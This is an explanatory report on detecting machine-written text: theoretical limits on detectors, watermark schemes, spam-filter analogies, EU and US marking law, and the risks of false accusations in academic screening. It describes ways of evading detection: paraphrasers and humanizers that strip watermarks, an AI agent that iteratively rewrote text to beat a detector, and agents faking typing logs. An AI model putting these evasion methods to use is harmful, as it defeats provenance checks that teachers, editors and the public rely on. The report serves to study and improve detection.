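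Real detectors may fall well short of the limit. If scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of the same width with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5, the best detector catches only about 16% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate.

### The impossibility argument

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the first limit into one on AUROC. Plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under the curve. Because d cannot exceed f + TV, the curve can never enter a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, whose two equal sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the whole square gives

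AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² / 2 = ½ + TV − TV² / 2

The table gives the limits for several distances.

| TV | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest balanced accuracy | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 60% | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 95% | 0.995 |

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as models improve, their text will become more like human text, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two will shrink and even the best detector will become unreliable. The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether TV does shrink.

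Two experiments provide evidence that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as models grow. In the first, researchers trained neural networks on an artificial language of three-token texts, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the language. The second compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with human web text. Real text has too many possible sequences to calculate TV directly, so the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead. The estimated distance fell as the model grew.

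This is weak evidence about current chatbots. GPT-2 learned only to imitate web text, whereas companies train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which can give their writing distinctive patterns. Sorting words into five groups also discards most of the differences between two texts, so the true distance could be much larger than the estimate.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed an early watermark for language models, object that TV is always close to 1. A computer chooses a model's words with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short seed into a fixed sequence of numbers. The model can therefore produce only one text per seed for a given prompt, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of those exact texts. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which would be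 computationally infeasible. For any detector that runs in a reasonable time, the limits are practically the same.

### Longer texts and more texts

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limits but argue that detection is still possible. They give the example of a social media account suspected of being a bot. An investigator can examine many of its posts, and small differences between human and machine text add up across them.

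Suppose 55% of a model's posts and 45% of people's posts contain some feature, such as a list. The posts are independent, and this feature is the only difference between the two sources. TV for a single post is 0.1. The table shows approximately how well the best possible detector does when it counts the feature across posts from the same source.

| Posts from one account | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
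|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1% |
| 100 | 84% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 98% |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n independent texts from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They estimate that the number of texts needed to tell the sources apart grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts. If the feature appeared in 52.5% of the model's posts and 47.5% of people's, the investigator would need about 2,000 posts to match the table's result for 500.

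A simple classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs of texts from the same source. The second text probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the AUROC would rise to only about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves and the two texts gave independent evidence. Pairing also turns a small training set into a much larger one, which may have helped.

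Sadasivan and colleagues respond that Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem needs independent samples, which detectors often don't have. A teacher, for example, can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. The sentences within an essay share a topic and a writer, so each one adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of the theorem for dependent sentences, but it requires more text, and the extra amount grows with the number of related sentences and how strongly they are related.

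Suppose a model imitates human writing perfectly in three essays out of ten and writes in an obvious machine style in the other seven. The total variation distance (TV) between its essays and human essays is then at most 0.7, so no detector can catch more than 71% of its essays at a 1% false positive rate. Longer essays don't raise this limit, because the model chooses its style once per essay. Ten separate essays by the model would almost certainly include some in the machine style. As Schnell notes, longer text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that detector's error rate need not approach zero.

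Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that machine text disguised well enough to pass every detector they tried one document at a time became distinguishable from human text again when they pooled enough documents from the same source. Pooling works less well when only some of the documents are machine-written, as with a student who used a chatbot for two essays out of eight.

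### How far apart are they now?

Nobody can calculate TV for real writing, but a detector's results give a minimum value. Rearranging the first limit gives TV ≥ d − f, so a detector that catches 95% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate shows that TV is at least 0.94. A detector that does badly shows little about TV, because another might do better on the same texts.

By this measure, human text and current machine text are still far apart. Muse-Glimmer is the most evasive model in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, yet a detector trained on the model's rewrites caught 97.4% of them, which implies a TV of about 0.96 or more. Ren and colleagues found that even single sentences are largely separable. Their detectors nearly always had a balanced accuracy above 89% on sentences from the model they were trained on, which implies a TV of at least 0.78. The adapted detector had a balanced accuracy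 of 94.4% on sentences that their AI agent had rewritten to evade detection, so TV was at least 0.89.

The decay measured so far comes mainly from detectors falling behind new models. The detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. The difference between those rates is about 0.03, while the distance between human text and the rewrites is at least 0.96. The detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites would also have failed if the model wrote like a person, but it didn't.

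These results apply to texts that a model has thoroughly reworded. Nakajima and Mizuno's lighter prompts produced rewrites that were harder to catch, even for detectors trained on the current version. Those detectors had little training data, so better detectors might do well on the same texts. But a rewrite that keeps most of a person's sentences must be closer to human writing.

The distance between human and machine text also depends on which sources are compared. Schnell argues that a detector faces many human sources and many machine ones. Machine text varies with the model, the prompt and even the generation settings. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that changing the settings alone could make near-perfect detectors useless.

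The group of people who write most like the model limits how well a detector can work. Suppose a generator's text is far from most people's writing, but 5% of writers have a style at a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.4 from it. A detector's false positive rate on that group is at least its detection rate minus the TV, so a detector that catches 90% of the generator's texts must flag at least 50% of the group's texts. If it flags nobody else, its overall false positive rate could be only 2.5%, which would hide the harm to that group.

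People who write in a second language are the best-known group at risk of having their work wrongly flagged as machine-written. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so machine assistance made them look more human to the detectors.

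The cause seems to have been the detectors' reliance on predictable wording rather than a lack of other differences between human and machine text. Jiang and colleagues later trained detectors specifically on essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate school, and reported near-perfect separation from ChatGPT's essays with no disadvantage for non-native writers. This is reassuring, but it covers only one standardized exam and an early chatbot, and doesn't show that every group's writing differs equally from every model's.

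### How the distance could shrink

The total variation distance between human and machine text could still shrink, because people are picking up some of the vocabulary of language models and developers could train models to write more like people. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues (a different team from Chakraborty's) in which Pangram detected only 3% of the output of models fine-tuned to match a particular author's style. This could be another case of a detector falling behind, since one trained on those models' output might catch it. But training a model to imitate one author is also the kind of training that would reduce the distance.

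Ren and colleagues consider it an open question whether models can converge on human writing, which is itself changing. Chakraborty and colleagues think an exact match would be very difficult because people write in so many ways. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap to narrow but not close completely.

Detection could become impractical long before human and machine text became identical. Under the first limit, a detector can catch 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least 0.89. Companies could keep that distance large by watermarking their models' output.

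### What counts as machine text?

These calculations assume that every text is either human or machine. Geng and Poibeau found that earlier surveys differ in how they define what detectors should detect. One definition covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include an essay with machine-corrected grammar. Another covers only output from a language model. In practice, detectors learn from models' responses to a few common prompts, which Geng and Poibeau point out are only a subset of what models can write.

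They suggest that researchers disagree about whether detection is possible largely because they make different assumptions about how much people intervene. Ren and colleagues, for example, left mixed texts out of their experiments, so they showed near-perfect separation only between human sentences and sentences that a model rewrote.

Even a perfect detector gives wrong answers if it was built for a different definition of machine text from the one its users apply. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays. A model wrote most of the text in 150 of them, corrected the grammar in another 250, and had no part in the other 600. A detector that perfectly identifies any machine involvement flags 400 essays. If the university allows grammar correction, 250 of those flags (62.5%) are wrong, and the detector has flagged 29% of the students who followed the rules. Further training on the same labels can't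 fix this.

Some definitions of machine text also produce a much smaller distance than others. Two students might write every sentence themselves, one from their own outline and the other from a chatbot's. Both essays count as human under a rule about who chose the words, but the second breaks a rule about who supplied the argument, even though the two may look alike. TV between essays with human arguments and essays with machine arguments could be close to 0 even when TV between human and machine wording is close to 1.

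Schnell gives his own paper as an example of mixed authorship. He posed the question and chose the argument's direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell then rewrote most sections and asked GPT-5.6 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to criticize the result. A detector might find traces of one of these stages in the wording, but readers know the full history only because Schnell recorded it.

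## Why has spam filtering lasted, and does machine-text detection have the same supports?

Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. Spammers kept rewriting their messages to get past filters, but only a small fraction of spam reached inboxes.

Spam filtering lasted because email services had, besides classifiers that read the messages, a steady supply of labels, evidence from outside the text, and opponents who had to send in bulk. The classifiers would not have been enough alone, because they age quickly. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. At Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, some techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of launch.

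### What holds a spam filter up

Spam filters can learn from labels supplied by the people who receive the mail. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then left it alone for many months while spammers learned which words to avoid. Hotmail later asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good, and engineers could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. Recipients are reliable judges of spam, and Cormack (2008) estimates in *Email Spam Filtering* that people seriously disagree about perhaps 3% of messages at most.

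Mail also carries evidence beyond its wording. Every message arrives from an internet address that the sender cannot hide, and email services share lists of addresses known to send spam. Spammers respond by moving to new addresses, often on home computers that criminals have infected and rent out. At least one operator charged $3 per computer per month.

Authentication checks that a message came from the domain it names, such as a bank's. Microsoft's Sender ID appeared in 2004, and about three years later almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with it. Spammers quickly adopted it too, by registering new domains and publishing correct records for them. But authentication was meant to help filters indirectly, by letting them build up a history for each domain, and a newly registered domain has none. Since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail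 addresses to authenticate them and to keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

Finally, spam is profitable only in bulk. Cormack estimates that a spammer can make a profit if one recipient in 10,000 responds, or even fewer. If a filter stops 99% of a campaign, the spammer has to send 100 times as many messages to get the same number of replies. Each message costs little to send, but the extra volume uses up clean sending addresses and gives recipients more chances to report the campaign. Some copies also reach decoy accounts that should never receive mail, which lets filters block similar messages.

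### Where the comparison fails

Cormack points out that spam must contain a payload, such as a product name, a link or a telephone number, because the sender gains nothing unless the recipient acts on it, so a spammer can disguise the payload but can't leave it out. Malware is similar, since a program that shows unwanted advertisements has to fetch them from somewhere. Machine text has no payload, and a humanizer can change every word as long as it keeps the meaning. That leaves detectors with the generator's habits of phrasing. Ren and colleagues could still find these habits in evasive text when they had a whole batch of it, but an evader has no reason to keep them.

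Readers can't label text as machine-written the way they label mail as spam. Someone who opens an unwanted advertisement knows at once that it is spam, but a teacher who reads a fluent essay usually can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote it, so detector makers don't get these labels.

Knowing the sender also helps less in detecting machine text than in filtering spam. A university already knows which student submitted an essay because the student logged in, but authentication doesn't show how the student produced it. A sender's history is weaker evidence too, since a student who wrote the last five essays unaided may use a chatbot for the sixth.

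Spam filters and machine-text detectors both let people trying to evade them experiment. Spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until one got through, much as Ren and colleagues' agent kept trying rewrites on Pangram. But the spammer then has to send the successful message to a great many people, some of whom report it, and the filter can learn to block the rest of the campaign. A student needs to get one essay past the detector only once, so updating the detector a week later doesn't help unless the university checks old essays again.

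A commercial humanizer is closer to a spammer, because it has to keep working for thousands of customers and leaves similar traces in all their texts. This may partly explain why Pangram caught nearly all the texts that Jabarian and Imas put through a well-known humanizer, but missed most of those from Ren and colleagues' agent, which searched for its own evasion method.

### What favours text detection

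In some respects, detecting machine text is easier than filtering spam. Spammers are numerous and invent their own disguises, whereas a few companies' models produce much of the world's machine text. The same patterns recur in millions of texts from each model, which makes it possible to pool many texts or adapt a detector to a batch.

Laws are also easier to enforce against companies like OpenAI and Google, which are easy to locate, than against spammers. The United States passed an anti-spam act in 2003, but it had only a limited effect because spammers could work from abroad and were hard to trace.

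These companies could help most simply by giving detector makers samples from a new model before its release. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, a detector trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them, so early samples would have prevented the collapses at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. The companies would have needed to supply a few thousand short texts. Early samples would not help against humanizers or changes in human writing.

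Companies can also build evidence of origin into the text itself, which would do for machine text some of what authentication does for mail.

### A watermark, step by step

A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, and a watermark uses those choices to carry a signal. Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper interview, reports an example from Xiang Li, the first author of the paper on OpenAI's textGrain watermark. The model has to complete the sentence "The weather today is very…", and "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. A simple scheme built on this example works as follows:

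1. The company keeps a secret key. A formula combines the key with the preceding three words and sorts the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words. The sorting looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it.
2. If "warm" is favoured here, the model chooses it 70% of the time instead of 50%. After three different words, "cold" may be the favoured one.
3. Over many contexts, each word is favoured equally often, so the model still writes "warm" and "cold" about equally often overall and readers notice nothing.
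4. To test a text, the company repeats the sorting for every word and counts how many were favoured. A person who doesn't have the key picks favoured words about half the time.

Suppose a passage consists of 100 such choices. A human passage will contain about 50 favoured words, and a watermarked one about 70. A detector that flags passages with 62 or more will catch about 97% of watermarked passages and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones.

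This test avoids natural drift almost entirely. A person writing in 2026 picks favoured words half the time, just as a person writing in 2010 did, so new habits of human writing don't raise the false positive rate. A new model doesn't lower the detection rate either, provided the company applies the same scheme to it. The tester has to count each repeated phrase only once, because otherwise a human text that often repeats a phrase of favoured words could exceed the threshold.

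Editing does more damage than the number of changed words suggests. In this scheme, replacing a word spoils the check on that word and on the next three, because the sorting of those three depended on it. If an editor replaces 10% of the words at random, about 66% of the checks still work (0.9⁴). The table compares this example with OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, as Fan reports them.

| Words replaced | Checks that survive in the example | Favoured words, out of 100 | Detection rate in the example | Detection rate in OpenAI's tests |
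|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 97% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 63 | 63% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% | 56 | 15% | 17% |

The example's numbers are invented, so the close match doesn't reveal how textGrain works, but it does show that a scheme of this kind should produce a steep loss.

Length and subject matter also affect watermark detection. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's test found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, but in only about 80% of 200-token ones, at a target of 1% false positives. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the writer has fewer words to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the same reason for weaker marks in factual passages and code. After the words "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia",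 only "Mathematica" is right, so there is no choice of words that could carry the watermark.

Watermarking schemes differ in how much they fix in advance. Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text, in which the key and the preceding words replace the random number that would otherwise determine the next word. In some schemes of this type, the same key and context always give the same word, which makes repeated answers to one prompt less varied. According to Fan, textGrain leaves the model some randomness and limits how much of it the watermark may use. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, addresses the same problem by using several hidden sets of keys. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

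### Paraphrasers and open-weight models

Paraphrasing replaces far more than a quarter of the words, and in Masrour and colleagues' test it left the SynthID watermark almost undetectable. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its mark, although light editing probably doesn't. The Next Web (2026) objects that the mark therefore catches honest users but misses deliberate evaders, who can have another model rewrite the text. This is largely right, but the evader needs a model that doesn't watermark its output, because otherwise the rewrite will replace the first company's mark with the second's.

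Models without watermarks are easy to find. Watermarking happens as the model picks each word and isn't built into its weights, so people who download a model and run it themselves can leave the watermark out. Anyone can download Muse-Glimmer, the model that was hardest for Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors to catch. A model trained on another model's watermarked output can pick up some of the watermark, but that would happen only by accident, and it would be an unreliable clue. Ordinary detectors are therefore still needed for open-weight models, and they also have to handle any humanizers people build from those models.

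Each company also has its own key, and Anthropic notes that its test can't recognize text from other companies' models. A teacher checking for five companies' watermarks would need five tests. Their false positives would add up as they did in Nakajima and Mizuno's union screen, to about 4.9% if each test wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. A European Commission (2026) study of marking methods for text lists interoperability, meaning a single way to detect every company's marks, among its criteria.

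Access is another difficulty. If a company opens its test to everyone, an evader can keep editing a text until the mark disappears. If the company restricts the test, teachers and editors can't use it. OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organizations. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but it had published no error rates by the middle of that month.

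Even a perfect test would tell most users less than they want to know. Anthropic says its mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A text that Claude only proofread may contain too few of the model's words for the mark to be detected, while one that Claude translated carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original.

Watermarks could still help text detectors by providing labelled training data. A text that passes a strict watermark test is almost certainly machine-written. If companies shared their tests with detector makers, the makers could collect real essays and articles of known origin instead of relying only on text they generate themselves. This would be the closest equivalent to the spam reports that email users send. However, the labelled texts would mostly be unedited, so a detector trained on them would still need other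 examples of evasive text.

### Searchable logs and signed records

A company could also log everything its models write and let people check whether an essay closely matches anything in the log. Searching by meaning instead of exact wording makes the check much harder to defeat by paraphrasing. Krishna and colleagues, whose paraphraser beat the detectors of 2023, proposed this defence. With a log of 15 million generated texts, it caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate.

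A real log would be much larger. A service that produced a billion answers a day at 2 kilobytes each would add about 2 terabytes a day, which is cheap to store. But as the log grows, a person's essay on a common subject becomes more likely to resemble something in it by chance. Privacy is probably the bigger obstacle. A company would have to keep users' conversations, and a searchable log could let an employer check whether anyone had asked a chatbot to write a particular resignation letter. A log also covers only the company's service, so it misses text from open-weight models that people run themselves.

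Signed provenance records are the closest technical match to authenticated mail. Claude attaches a signed note to images and some other files using C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The signature makes tampering evident, but the note belongs to the file rather than the words, so it is lost when someone copies the text elsewhere.

Email authentication has lasted partly because honest senders maintain it. A bank, for example, wants its mail to carry a valid signature because the signature helps the mail arrive. These marks on machine text all depend instead on people who may have good reason to remove them, such as a student who used a chatbot against the rules.

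Records of the writing process, such as drafts, edits and typing logs, let honest writers control the evidence again. Writers have a reason to keep these records because they support their claim to have written the text. But an AI agent can produce a typing log too, and the language models in the *Humanly* study often failed to spot it. Sender ID had a similar weakness at first, when spammers published valid records for new domains. Email services could wait for each domain to build up a history, but most writers submit too few texts for that. Relying on such records also burdens people who write on paper or in programs that don't keep a history.

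### What the law requires, and which companies comply

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2. The duty now covers both old and new systems.

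A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. According to the law firm Freshfields, it requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) and makes logs and fingerprints, which are stored traces of past outputs, optional. An earlier draft gave logs a larger role. According to Mondaq, it let companies rely on them where neither watermarks nor metadata are reliable, such as for text.

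The 200-token limit is a compromise between detection and writing quality. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that critics had said watermarks must make text worse because they influence word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The companies' own tests support this so far. Google found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers, and OpenAI found no meaningful loss on standard benchmarks. But OpenAI's test missed about one in five passages at 200 tokens, which suggests that many passages just above the limit will escape detection.

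The providers' part of the code had 103 signatories by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, were not on the list. They still have to obey the act if they offer their systems in the EU, because the code is only one way to show compliance.

The companies have gone about marking text in different ways:

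| Company | Text it marks | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's output, with SynthID | Google holds the key |
| Anthropic | Output of new Claude models worldwide, with older models to follow | A public detection service was planned in August |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, and elsewhere only for business customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

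Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 5, 2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and in it the company promised to introduce its watermark in the EU over the following weeks. So an essay written in Ohio with ChatGPT will normally carry no watermark, while one written with a new Claude model will. Mistral has published a watermark and a test for it, and Meta and Microsoft have committed themselves by signing the code.

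California's AI Transparency Act does much less for text. Its first duties took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), and apply to generative AI services that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly users. These services must embed hidden disclosures in their output, offer users a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool. The act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but legislators removed the word "text" from the duties, which cover only images, video and audio, according to LexBlog. From January 1, 2027, websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures, according to CalMatters. That rule covers the open-weight models that avoid watermarking, but only for images, video and audio.

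## What can an ageing detector safely be used for?

Watermarks cover only some models' text, and a full rewrite usually removes them, so schools, journals and websites still rely mostly on detectors. A detector that may fail at the next model release can still be useful, depending on how much harm its mistakes do and whether anyone can find and correct them.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, 1,000 of them written by models. The table uses the detection rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for GPT-5 and for their combined screen of 23 detectors. The 3% false positive rate is the rough estimate for ten years of change in human writing.

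| Detector | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date (99% detection, 1% false positives) | 990 | 90 | 92% | 10 |
| After a new model cuts detection to 26.6% | 266 | 90 | 75% | 734 |
| After human writing changes (3% false positives) | 990 | 270 | 79% | 10 |
| After both changes | 266 | 270 | 50% | 734 |
| Combined screen (98.6% detection, 11.9% false positives) | 986 | 1,071 | 48% | 14 |

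An editor who looked only at the total would see flags fall from 1,080 to 356 after the new model's release and might conclude that fewer authors were using AI.

Suppose the journal considers acting against a human author k times as bad as letting a machine text through. Acting on every flag is then worthwhile only if correct flags outnumber wrong ones by more than k to 1. The ratio of correct to wrong flags is 11 to 1 for the up-to-date detector, about 3 to 1 after the new model, and slightly below 1 to 1 for the combined screen. A journal that sets k at 100 shouldn't act on flags alone from any of these detectors.

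A stricter detector can do much better. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno submitted and caught about 20% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. At those rates, it would catch about 200 of the 1,000 machine texts and wrongly flag about two human ones, or about 100 correct flags for every false one. If its actual false positive rate were at the top of the confidence interval, the ratio would be about 20 to 1. So a detector's flags can remain fairly trustworthy even when it misses most of a new model's text.

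### Accusing one person

False flags do the most harm when they lead to an accusation, because the person can lose a degree, a job or a reputation. The risk also grows with each essay checked. A student who submits 40 essays to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. With a false positive rate of one in 5,000, the chance is 0.8%. In practice the errors are probably not independent. A student whose style resembles a model's may get several false flags, which a teacher could easily mistake for confirmation.

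In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing went to a short story that Pangram classified as almost entirely machine-written. According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), the author says the story is entirely his own work, and the company says its tool wrongly identifies AI use in one of 24,000 cases. The odds against the author also depend on how many stories are machine-written and how many of those Pangram catches, so they aren't simply 24,000 to 1. Checking 24,000 human-written stories should produce about one false flag, and that story would make the news. But if models wrote 1% of published stories and Pangram caught 90% of those, correct flags would still outnumber false ones by about 200 to 1.

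The flag would therefore be strong evidence if the company's error rate holds for literary fiction by writers like this one, but that is hard to check. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 165 human fiction passages, while Originality.ai flagged 16. Zero flags in 165 passages is still consistent with a false positive rate of nearly 2%.

A correct flag can also support a false accusation. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*, reports that a detector flagged a mathematics professor's opinion article as partly AI-assisted, while the professor says she used AI only for editing. The flag and her account can both be correct. Schnell separates three questions: whether a text resembles machine writing, how someone produced it, and whether a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A detector score addresses only the first.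 People who post scores online to name and shame writers, a practice the Reuters Institute describes, treat a score as answering all three.

### Is a score ever enough?

The case for acting on scores has become much stronger since 2023. Epoch AI found no false flags from Pangram or GPTZero on 495 human passages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for both tools on application essays submitted before ChatGPT. Requarth criticized the industry in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, but added a correction in April 2026 conceding that Pangram is quite accurate on fully machine-written text from major models.

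Some of the case against using detectors relies on old tests. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) calls detection unreliable, largely because of 2023 research in which all 14 tools tested were less than 80% accurate and other tools flagged most essays by non-native speakers. Those results are weak evidence about the best current detectors. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a newer comparison of four detectors and its conclusion that they "should not be used as sole evidence in high-stakes decision-making." That comparison included only 40 fully human documents, too few to measure a low false positive rate.

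The choice of product also matters a great deal, since false positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6% among commercial tools in a study described by the University of Florida (2026). Traynor, a co-author, said that people can't use the tools to adjudicate such cases because careers are at stake. The worst tools clearly aren't fit for this, but the range is too wide for the study to be a good guide to the best one.

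Even a very accurate detector will falsely flag some human writing, because some people's writing resembles a model's. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) therefore recommends that universities measure false positives separately for different groups of students before using a detector.

More seriously, a detector can be more likely to flag an honest author who asked a model for better wording than someone who disguised a fully generated text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero often flagged abstracts that a model had only lightly edited, but each flagged fewer than 4% of fully generated abstracts that a commercial humanizer had rewritten. The paper concludes that a score should count as weak evidence and that institutions should always examine the drafting history as well.

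These positions are more compatible than they look. The favourable tests mostly compare untouched human text with fully generated text, so they support using a strict detector to choose which texts to examine more closely. The objections concern penalties, which require an institution to know what the author did. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) takes a similar middle view, recommending training and rules agreed across an institution instead of outright bans or decisions by individual instructors.

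### Screening submissions

Screening affects many people at once, but an organizer can ask questions before deciding. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track did this for only some authors. Its policy allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs scanned the submissions with Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a paper into passages, classifies each one, and reports the share classified as machine-written (NeurIPS, 2026). At the default passage length of 250 to 350 words, Pangram classified 28.2% of the papers as entirely machine-written.

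The chairs worried that the detector could flag a long passage when a model had written only part of it. They switched to passages of about 100 words, which reduced the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter passages also made detection harder, and only seven of ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely still scored at least 90%.

| Score | Other grounds | Papers | Outcome |
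|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected without appeal |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers including one with a high score | 79 | Rejected without appeal |
| At least 50% | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the author proved compliance by June 15 |

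The 123 authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits, and an analysis showing that the model had added no new substance. The chairs published their explanation on June 2, before the deadline, so it doesn't include the results of the appeals.

To check for false positives, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, and all of them scored below 50%. They also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite passages from ten of those papers in different ways. Pangram flagged none of the edits that the policy clearly allowed, but with only ten passages for each kind of edit, the true false-positive rate for any one kind could be as high as about 26%.

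Other tests suggest that detectors are weakest on text edited within the rules. Pangram flagged most of the lightly edited abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that it classified about 75% of model-polished reviews as human. GPTZero classified only 10.5% of them as human. The tests used different models, prompts and versions, so a conference can't assume that a detector will pass editing that the conference considers light. The NeurIPS threshold probably posed little risk to authors who wrote unaided, but more to those who had a model polish every paragraph. The 77 authors rejected on the score alone had no ordinary way to explain themselves.

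The other grounds were also less independent than they look, because another rejection or high-scoring paper usually relied on the same detector. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* describes a complaint by a rejected researcher, who ran Pangram on the chairs' papers and got scores of 24% to 69%. Those scores are below the 80% threshold and don't show that Pangram was wrong, but they illustrate why a middling score needs an explanation from the author.

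Enforcement was probably uneven too. In Epoch AI's test, the same Pangram version missed 16 of 33 passages in which Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated scientists' writing. Authors who broke the rule this way could have passed while others were rejected.

PNAS Nexus lists the same product, Pangram, among the software that may assist its editors, but it has a different rule on AI use. Authors may use AI to draft or edit text if they name the tool and its version, according to *PNAS Nexus AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. A flag there can lead to a question about a missing disclosure, which an author can answer. Authors who break the rules still risk rejection, retraction or a ban on future submissions. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, guidance for medical journals, advises editors to ask authors about AI use and not to upload manuscripts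 to AI systems that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors agree. NeurIPS arranged for Pangram to keep none of its data.

Universities also differ in how they treat detectors. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) encourages researchers to run their own text through Turnitin's detector before submitting it. If a passage they wrote themselves scores above 20%, UAB encourages them to document the basis for it, which lets them collect evidence before anyone accuses them. The University of Kentucky calls detectors a controversial way to enforce academic integrity and warns that their accuracy can change within a semester.

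### Watching for mass posting

A website looking for automated accounts can judge many posts together, so individual errors matter less. Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* (2025) discusses consumer reviews, which influence what people buy. Suppose a site investigates any account with at least three flagged posts out of 20. If its detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, the site will investigate about 0.1% of human accounts. If the detector catches only 26.6% of a new model's posts, the site will still find 93% of accounts that post only that model's text.

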